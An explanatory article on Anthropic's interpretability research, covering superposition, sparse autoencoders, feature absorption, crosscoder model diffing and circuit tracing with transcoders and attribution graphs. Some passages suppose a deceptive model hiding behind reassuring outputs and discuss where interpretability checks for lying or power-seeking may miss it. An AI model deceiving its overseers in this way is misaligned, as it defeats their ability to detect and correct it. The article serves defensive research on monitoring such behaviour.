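# Anthropic's Bet on Dictionary Learning and Circuit Tracing

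## Why Anthropic set out to decompose its models

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers, much as a programmer reconstructs readable source code from a compiled program. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, made it central to its research from the start. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's historical aim as full understanding, which meant splitting a network into parts that a person can interpret, then working out how the parts combine to produce its behavior. Since 2023, much of the effort has gone into two techniques. Dictionary learning turns a model's internal numbers into a long list of candidate concepts, and circuit tracing maps how those concepts lead to an answer.

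Developers need such work because they don't write a language model's behaviour by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's predictions improve, and the developers don't know how the resulting system works. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traces many worries about AI to this opacity. A company that can only observe a model's outputs will struggle to rule out that it is deceiving people, since a deceptive model would produce reassuring outputs.

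### From a prompt to a prediction

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the right prediction is "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the model seems to need an intermediate step.

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. If each word of the prompt is one token, there are eight vectors. These are the model's first activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Activations change with every prompt, while the model's weights, set during training, stay the same.

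The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector at each position the "residual stream" in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back instead of replacing the vector, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

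The model alternates between two kinds of layer. One kind, the attention layer, moves information between positions. It has several heads that work in parallel. For position i, each head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to i, then adds the sum over j of A_ij·W_O·W_V·x_j to the stream at position i. Here x_j is the stream at position j, and the matrices W_V and W_O determine what information the head reads from there and in what form it writes it at position i. In the example, the stream at "is" starts with information about only the word "is". A model with no layers could only guess whatever tends to follow "is" in general. Attention heads have to bring in information about Dallas, "state" and "capital" before "Austin" becomes a sensible guess.

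An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works within one position and typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The simplest, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its own fixed direction to the stream, scaled by the result. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the final vector at "is" and turns the scores into probabilities.

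### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The obvious thing to look for in the MLP layers is a Texas neuron, one that fires when, and only when, Texas is relevant. Researchers had some reason to expect one. Amodei recounts that earlier work on vision models had found neurons for wheels and cars, and had even shown that a car neuron responds to wheel neurons firing below the car.

There is also a structural reason to start with neurons. Rotating the axes of the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behaviour, so in principle no single coordinate of the stream should have a particular meaning. In an MLP layer, by contrast, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with individual neurons.

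In language models this mostly failed. Anthropic's researchers found some readable neurons, but Amodei calls the vast majority "an incoherent pastiche" of different words and concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic. A set of reading notes, *Toy Models of Superposition, 2022*, gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cats' legs and cars. Others had met the problem before Anthropic did. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several earlier cases, including 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of the analysis in their 2021 paper because they had made so little progress on them, which they called a major weakness.

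When a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its weights become hard to interpret, as well as the neuron itself. Suppose a neuron fires at "Dallas" but also for legal citations and recipes. Its firing is then weak evidence that Texas has come up, and a large weight from it to a later neuron is even less informative. The weights encode the model's procedure, but a person can interpret a weight only if they understand what it connects.

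### The superposition hypothesis

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation and tested it on very small networks. In this account, the meaningful units are features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one understandable concept. When several features are active at once, the activation is their sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where W_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is its strength. A direction may involve a single neuron or hundreds of them. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Some neurons must then take part in several features, which makes those neurons hard to interpret individually.

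(What counts as a feature is less settled than this makes it sound. The authors worked with a rough definition, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that it was slightly circular.)

The hypothesis requires that overlap between features do little harm, and two facts limit the harm. The first is that a space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Two directions picked at random in 10,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.01, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Overlap still causes some interference, because an active feature makes every direction it overlaps with look slightly active too.

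Most concepts are also absent from most text. The authors point out that language models know about them and other people with only a modest public presence, who presumably turn up far less than once in a million tokens. Two features that rare will hardly ever be active together, so it matters little that their directions overlap.

The toy model takes a list x of n feature values, compresses it into m dimensions, fewer than n, as h = Wx, and approximates the original list as y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset for each feature. Training penalises the squared difference between y and x. In one experiment the network had five features, some more important than others, and only two dimensions. When the features were active all or nearly all of the time, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the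 time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The geometry of a regular pentagon shows why rarity matters so much here. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and corners that are not neighbours have a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is on at strength 1, the readings are 0.31 for each neighbour and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative offset removes the 0.31, so the rebuilt list is about right (the offset also lowers the true reading, but slightly longer vectors compensate). If two features that are not neighbours are on, the reading is 0.62 for the corner between them and only 0.19 for each of the two real ones. After the offset, the output contains a feature that was never there and has lost both that were.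 If each of the five features is independently active half the time, two or more are active together on 81 per cent of inputs. The figure falls to 8 per cent if each is active a tenth of the time, and to 0.1 per cent if each is active a hundredth of the time.

With thousands of dimensions instead of two, any single overlap can be tiny, but many small overlaps can add up, which limits how many features a network can pack in. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues work out that the number of dimensions m needed for n features must grow at least in proportion to −n(1−S)log(1−S), where S is the fraction of the time that each feature is absent. The number of usable features therefore grows in proportion to the layer's width, not exponentially with it, but the number per dimension rises steeply as features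 get rarer.

The same paper tested whether a network can compute with overlapping features as well as store them. The authors trained networks with 40 neurons to take the absolute value of 100 features. The straightforward solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were dense, every neuron responded to a single feature, and when they were extremely rare, every neuron responded to many. Between these extremes, networks contained both kinds of neuron, and many of the mixed neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to a few others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would think it responded to just one feature. Researchers had already noticed this pattern in real language models, which hints that those models may also compute with overlapping features.

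It is unclear how far these results apply to a model like Claude. *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is very unclear what can be generalised to real networks, and expresses the least confidence in its findings about geometry. Mixed neurons don't prove the superposition hypothesis either. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they can arise without superposition. In the simplest, a network has no more features than dimensions but represents them at an angle to its neurons. Some researchers have since argued that neurons are readable after all. Researchers still use the toy model to study when features start to overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that represent few enough features to keep them all perpendicular from networks whose features must overlap, and which may still leave some features unrepresented.

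### The plan that followed

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a model has an orderly list of features that its individual neurons don't show clearly, and the first job is to recover that list. The 2022 paper considered three approaches. The first is to build models without superposition. Anthropic had already taken a step in this direction with *Softmax Linear Units* (June 2022), which used a different nonlinear function to raise the share of neurons that seemed understandable. But superposition probably makes a model much more capable for its size, so removing it would reduce performance. The second approach is to take an ordinary model and look for the feature directions afterwards, and the third is to combine the first two.

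Dictionary learning leaves the model unchanged, but it has its own difficulties. Nobody knows in advance how many features there are to find. Elhage and colleagues also expected the computation to involve something like a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, from which researchers would try to extract a description perhaps a thousand times larger than the original.

The second step is to find the connections between features. For the Dallas question, Amodei describes a "Dallas" feature that triggers a "Texas" feature, after which "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". "Texas" is the intermediate step that the prompt left out, and in principle researchers can now identify it.

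The third step is to use features and connections to check a model for problems. In 2022 it was unclear how anyone could show that a model would never deliberately deceive. Someone with a complete list of features could at least check every one and argue that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. The search would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to test for. In 2025, Amodei described a "brain scan" that developers would run on a new model to look for tendencies to lie or seek power, then repeat as they corrected what they found.

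Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team's publication site, began in December 2021 with the mathematical framework and added the toy models in September 2022. *Towards Monosemanticity* presented the team's first large feature dictionary in October 2023, for a single-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* followed in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model in which, by Amodei's count, the team found over 30 million features. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* and its companion *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how features interact inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic was still publishing on feature dictionaries in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* included a new variant. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year towards present-day safety work.

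### What made it a bet

Most of this plan's practical value comes at the end, because a check can't cover a feature that nobody has found. A partial list may expose some problems but can't rule any out. In 2025 Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Thirty million features would be about 3 per cent of a billion.

In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah, who leads this line of research, acknowledged that starting from the smallest parts was in many ways "a very strange decision" when one could start from the questions that matter for safety. He did so because people who look for something in particular in a neural network are easily misled. A researcher who expects a dog-head detector in a vision model can train a simple classifier on one layer's activations and apparently find one, even though the layer detects only snouts, fur and eyes, which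 together predict a dog's head very well. Olah wanted to start with small claims about features and circuits that researchers can verify, and later build on them to study larger structures and make claims about safety. Getting from there to a claim such as "this model will never lie" would require solving superposition and making the analysis work on very large models. Olah wrote that this ambition had "a significant chance of not working".

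Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its team moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems on which it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's plan was ambitious in that sense, but not entirely all-or-nothing, since Amodei expected each advance to make it somewhat easier to diagnose a model's problems. In 2025 he still saw a gap between theory and practical value, but he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years on the trajectory of the time. Anthropic's stated goal was to detect most model problems by 2027.

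## How dictionary learning extracts features

Dictionary learning uses only a model's activations. Researchers run a large body of text through the trained model, record the activations at one point inside it, and search for a set of directions (the dictionary) such that each recorded activation is approximately the sum of a few of them. They don't specify which concepts to look for. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, so any one activation can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Only the requirement that few directions be active at a time narrows these down.

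### The sparse autoencoder

Anthropic's tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation x and tries to rebuild it from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its encoder computes the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how far x points in the direction that one feature responds to. The bias b shifts the result up or down, and ReLU sets anything negative to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x′ = W_dec f. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, so x′ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. (Anthropic's versions also add a constant vector, which the example below doesn't need.)

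Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make the following loss small on average, over billions of activations:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Reducing the squared error makes the reconstruction more accurate. Reducing the sum of the strengths, called an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity, and the researchers choose λ to set the balance between the two. An SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making every strength tiny and every direction very long, so Anthropic's researchers have either fixed the length of the directions at one or multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

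In a two-dimensional example, the activation is x = (2, 0.1) and the two features have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The encoder projects x onto these directions and adds a bias of −0.5 to each result, giving 1.5 and −0.4. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so the features are 1.5 and 0. The reconstruction is (1.5, 0), and the squared error is 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.26. Without the bias, the features would be 2 and 0.1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but both features would be active.

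The better version depends on λ. If λ is 1, the sparse version has a loss of 0.26 + 1.5 = 1.76 and the perfect version has a loss of 2.1, so training leads to the sparse version even though it is inaccurate. When the directions are perpendicular, the best bias is −λ/2, so training would settle on exactly −0.5 here. If λ is 0.2, the sparse version with the same biases has a loss of 0.56 and the perfect version has a loss of 0.42, so training would settle on biases closer to zero.

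Of the 0.26 error, 0.01 comes from dropping the small feature and 0.25 from reporting the large feature as 1.5 instead of 2. The penalty grows with a feature's strength, so it reduces even the features that should be on. Researchers call this shrinkage. One common alternative, TopK, removes the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each activation. With k = 1 and no bias, it would return (2, 0) here, with an error of 0.01.

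Researchers hope that if a network stores rare concepts as overlapping directions, the sparsest accurate description of its activations will use those same directions. The loss has no term for meaning, so they have to check this afterwards by looking at the features.

### A one-layer model, 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, about the smallest model that has the problem. They had already given up on building models without superposition, because they had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

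Training on next-token prediction can favour an ambiguous neuron, which fires in more than one context, over a neuron that fires in only one. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and meets four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that context's token correctly but must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

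The team also decided against more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because they worried these might recover features that the model itself can't detect. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly detect any feature the encoder can. Outside Anthropic, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at the same technique in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024).

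Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent where it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding it at its maximum pushed the output towards Arabic. These effects are better evidence than the activations alone, because the SAE is trained without information about what the model does with a feature afterwards. No single neuron would have revealed the feature, since the neuron that tracked it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

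The authors picked that feature because it was easy to check, so they also rated features and neurons more broadly. A human annotator tried to explain each one and scored the explanation for confidence, specificity and consistency. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. To test more features, they had Claude explain each one from examples, then use only that explanation to predict how strongly the feature would respond to new text. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also judged from the explanation whether a feature makes a given token more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

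To check whether an SAE picks up patterns in the text rather than in the model, the team trained a dictionary on a control model with shuffled weights. This dictionary contained many features for single tokens. Other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code, and the team could make little sense of them. So the richer features seem to depend on what the model has learned.

### Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024

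It was an open question whether dictionary learning would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They used the residual stream because it is smaller than an MLP layer, and took it from halfway through the network because abstract features seemed likely to be there. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active.

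Many features were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as staying at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features. Amodei's count of over 30 million features in this model appears to include the dead ones.

The working features were often more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fired on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme but did not fire on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other coding mistakes. The researchers then steered the model by changing this feature's value while the model ran. When they set it to three times its usual maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a nonexistent error. Setting it to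 a large negative value on faulty code made the model give the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

The best-known feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes dictionaries trained only on text. When this feature was held at ten times its maximum activation, Claude identified itself as the bridge. Anthropic used the same technique to create "Golden Gate Claude", which, Amodei recounts, brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. This is strong evidence that the feature influences the model in the way its label suggests. It is weaker evidence about the feature's role in ordinary use, where activations are far lower.

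The checks also tested whether features fired on the wrong text more thoroughly than whether they missed the right text. Claude 3 Opus rated the text on which selected features fired and judged the strong activations highly consistent with their labels. Testing whether a feature fires *whenever* its concept is present proved difficult at scale, and the team mostly left it to future work. For a feature meant to warn of deception, the second test would matter more. Templeton and colleagues did find features related to lying and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into them, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

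### What a dictionary leaves out

An SAE splits each activation into a part that its features explain and a remainder, x − x′, that they don't. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Some of the remainder is shrinkage and some is presumably features that the dictionary lacks, but its size doesn't indicate how much comes from each.

Unexplained variance can matter more or less to a model than its size suggests, so Bricken and colleagues also replaced their one-layer model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. With 4,096 features, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement that the MLP layer normally provides, and with 131,072 features it kept 94.5 per cent. They warned against treating these percentages as the share of the model they understood, because they expected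 each further gain to require more and more features.

The tail of rare concepts is easier to see in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. They then checked 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary with N working features had a roughly even chance of including a concept that occurs once in N tokens, or slightly less often. For the largest dictionary, that means about once in 12 million tokens.

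By the same rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Amodei's lower estimate for a small model was a billion concepts. Twelve million features would be 1.2 per cent of that. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, training data must grow in proportion too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the dictionaries as probably "orders of magnitude short" of complete, and estimates that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

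A dictionary can represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. But New York City would not appear in the list of features, and the plan to check every feature for danger relies on that list. The text used for training also contained none of the human–assistant dialogue on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude, so concepts that come up mainly in such dialogue would have counted as rare.

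### Splitting and absorption

Besides adding new concepts, larger dictionaries divide old ones into finer ones, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest.

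Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of fine-grained features, which an unlimited dictionary would recover, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes it. If so, the exact size of the dictionary would matter less than one might think. Some splits are harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l, and anyone who wants all the L words can use both.

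Chanin and colleagues also found a worse failure, which they named feature absorption. They studied SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, and mostly did, but it did not fire on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", fired instead and also supplied the information about the first letter. This second feature pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the first, but it fired about five times as strongly. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the second feature, that feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

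The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, both present at strength 1. An SAE that activates a feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature points along the sum of the two directions instead, it can rebuild the activation equally well on its own at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. This works because "short" always starts with S, so the combined direction is never wrong.

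To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues built artificial data from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the other two unaffected. The team found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, and changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove it.

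Concepts that matter for safety are likely to form hierarchies like this too. Misleading flattery, for example, is a form of deception. A deception feature could then look right in every example a researcher inspects and still miss the cases that a more specific feature has absorbed.

### Different features from different seeds

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is one ideal set of features. If so, separate training runs should find much the same features, and the 2023 results gave some support to this. The team trained a second one-layer model from a different random start. Its dictionary also contained an Arabic feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first model's Arabic feature.

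In a more systematic test, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same data in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

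Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others. Two larger dictionaries for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent.

The unshared features were harder to explain on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no sign of the citation feature.

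It isn't clear what percentage of Claude's features would be shared. Most of these SAEs used TopK, while Anthropic's 2023 and 2024 dictionaries used the L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with L1 and smaller dictionaries reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared. But larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage, and Anthropic's were far larger. Longer training raised the percentage.

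Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model. Their results don't refute the idea of an ideal set of features, since two dictionaries that each captured only part of a very long list would also differ. But good-looking features don't show that a dictionary is complete, because two quite different dictionaries can both have them.

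### Averaging over a whole turn

Even an imperfect dictionary produces more output than anyone can read. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply yields 50,000 feature activations, many of which concern syntax or word choice. In June 2026 Anthropic published preliminary work from its fellows programme on the turn-averaged SAE, a variant that addresses this problem. The researchers average the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn and train an SAE to reconstruct that average, so the same reply yields 100 active features.

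They tested it on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. An ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor wants to know.

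Averaging loses detail. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, tried to identify the right turn among ten candidates from the features alone. It succeeded 74 per cent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 per cent with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific phrases. When asked which set of features described the turn more completely, the judge preferred the turn-averaged ones 77 per cent of the time. The variant makes a dictionary quicker to use, but it does not obviously address rare concepts or absorption.

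### Crosscoders and comparing models

An ordinary SAE covers one layer. Because information stays in the residual stream, the same concept can appear in layer after layer, and separate SAEs will list it each time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a version that handles several layers at once. A crosscoder computes a single list of features from all of them:

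f = ReLU(W¹x¹ + W²x² + … + b)

Here x¹, x² and so on are the activations at each layer. Each layer has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's activation from the shared list. A feature can therefore point in a different direction at each layer, or have no effect at some of them. The penalty multiplies the feature's strength by the sum of the lengths of its directions, so every layer the feature affects adds to the penalty.

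On a model with 18 layers, a crosscoder achieved a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features. It needed about twice the computing power to match them when the comparison was by cost. A later paper, *fmxcoders*, questions whether the features really span layers. It reports that the directions of a typical crosscoder feature have similar lengths across layers, but that only one or two layers on average determine whether the feature fires. (Lindsey and colleagues also tried a relative of the crosscoder that predicts what the MLP layers add to the stream, the cross-layer transcoder.)

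The same equations work if x¹ and x² come from two different models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of one model during training. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compare an ordinary small model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They find significantly fewer unique features in the mixture-of-experts model.

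For safety, the natural comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers hope to review a new model by examining what changed, as programmers do with software. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to produce it. They then compared the length of each feature's direction in the two models. A feature whose direction is long in one model and has almost no length in the other belongs only to the first.

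Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, and the two shared the rest. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not. The authors suspect these are old concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. Some of the features found only in the base model made sense immediately, such as those for exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflict with Claude's training.

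About 1 per cent of the dictionary was thus specific to one model, few enough features for people to look through, but most of them were not immediately interpretable. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to more unrelated things, and to fire more often, than shared ones. A reviewer of the changes would most need to read these exclusive features, but crosscoders made them the hardest to understand.

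## How transcoders and attribution graphs trace a computation

A feature dictionary shows which concepts are present in a model's activations, but not how the model gets from one to the next. For the Dallas question, an SAE might find features for Dallas, Texas and capital cities at the final word. The same features could appear whether the model works out the state and then its capital, or has memorised "Austin" as the answer to questions about Dallas and capitals and never uses the Texas feature.

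To tell these apart, researchers need to know how strongly one feature drives another, but MLP layers make this hard to measure. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from feature A and 1 from feature B, subtracts 1.5 and applies ReLU. Its output is 0.5 when both features are active and 0 when only one is, so there is no single right way to divide the 0.5 between A and B. Thousands of such neurons can lie between an SAE feature in one layer and an SAE feature in the next.

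### From autoencoders to transcoders

A transcoder replaces those neurons with features. An SAE reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output. Like an SAE, it has only a few features active at a time. Each feature detects a pattern in the layer's input and adds a direction to its output. The features still have cut-offs, as the neurons did, but a person may be able to interpret the features. The direct connection through the residual stream between two features at the same text position is a fixed number, the dot product of the first feature's output direction and the second feature's input direction.

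Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers. The features at layer l read the residual stream x(l) at that layer:

a(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The CLT then predicts the MLP output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

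y′(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model, for example, has one encoder direction and up to 16 decoder directions, one for each layer from 3 to 18. Training minimises the squared error ‖y′(l) − y(l)‖², summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. For each feature, the penalty is λ·tanh(c·‖W_dec‖·a), where a is the feature's strength, ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all its decoder directions combined, and λ and c are constants the researchers choose. Tanh levels off at 1, reaching 0.76 for an input of 1 and 0.96 for an input of 2, so making a strong feature stronger adds little to the penalty. This should shrink feature strengths less than the L1 penalty of the earlier SAEs did.

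Connecting features to many layers shortens the resulting explanations. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer, so later layers must amplify early information or it gets drowned out. With a separate transcoder at each layer, every round of amplification appears as another step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features this way. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to follow, but it may leave out steps that the original model takes.

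CLTs also take a lot of compute to train, because each feature needs separate decoder directions for the later layers. Anthropic's researchers estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on Google's Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100. They found that CLTs still used compute at least as efficiently as per-layer transcoders, because they needed far fewer features to perform equally well.

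### The replacement model

With a trained CLT, researchers can build a replacement model, which uses CLT features in place of all the MLP layers and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues did this for a small 18-layer research model. Their largest CLT for it had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They tested only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure. Mismatches arise partly because errors accumulate as those in earlier layers alter the input to later layers' features.

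For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time, the largest CLT had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Although it had three times as many features as the small model's CLT, its normalised reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7 per cent compared with 11.5 per cent.

The replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, and researchers can't use it to explain an answer it doesn't reproduce. They adjust it to each prompt by running the original model and recording the difference between the true MLP output and the cross-layer transcoder's prediction at every layer and position. They then add these differences back as constants, which become error nodes in the graph.

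They also freeze the attention pattern (the weights A_ij) and the normalisation denominators at their values on that prompt. The denominators are the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream before passing it to a layer, to control its scale. Both quantities normally depend nonlinearly on the activations. Once they are constants, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

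The result, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence for the explanation. A useless set of features would also reproduce the output, with the error nodes contributing nearly all of it.

### From edges to a readable graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation multiplied by a connection weight:

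A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

The weight w(s→t) covers every route from the source s to the target t that doesn't pass through another feature. Along each route, the source's output either stays in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by A_ij·W_O·W_V. The researchers take the dot product of each resulting vector with the target's encoder direction and add up the results. Because the attention weights are frozen, the total is a single number.

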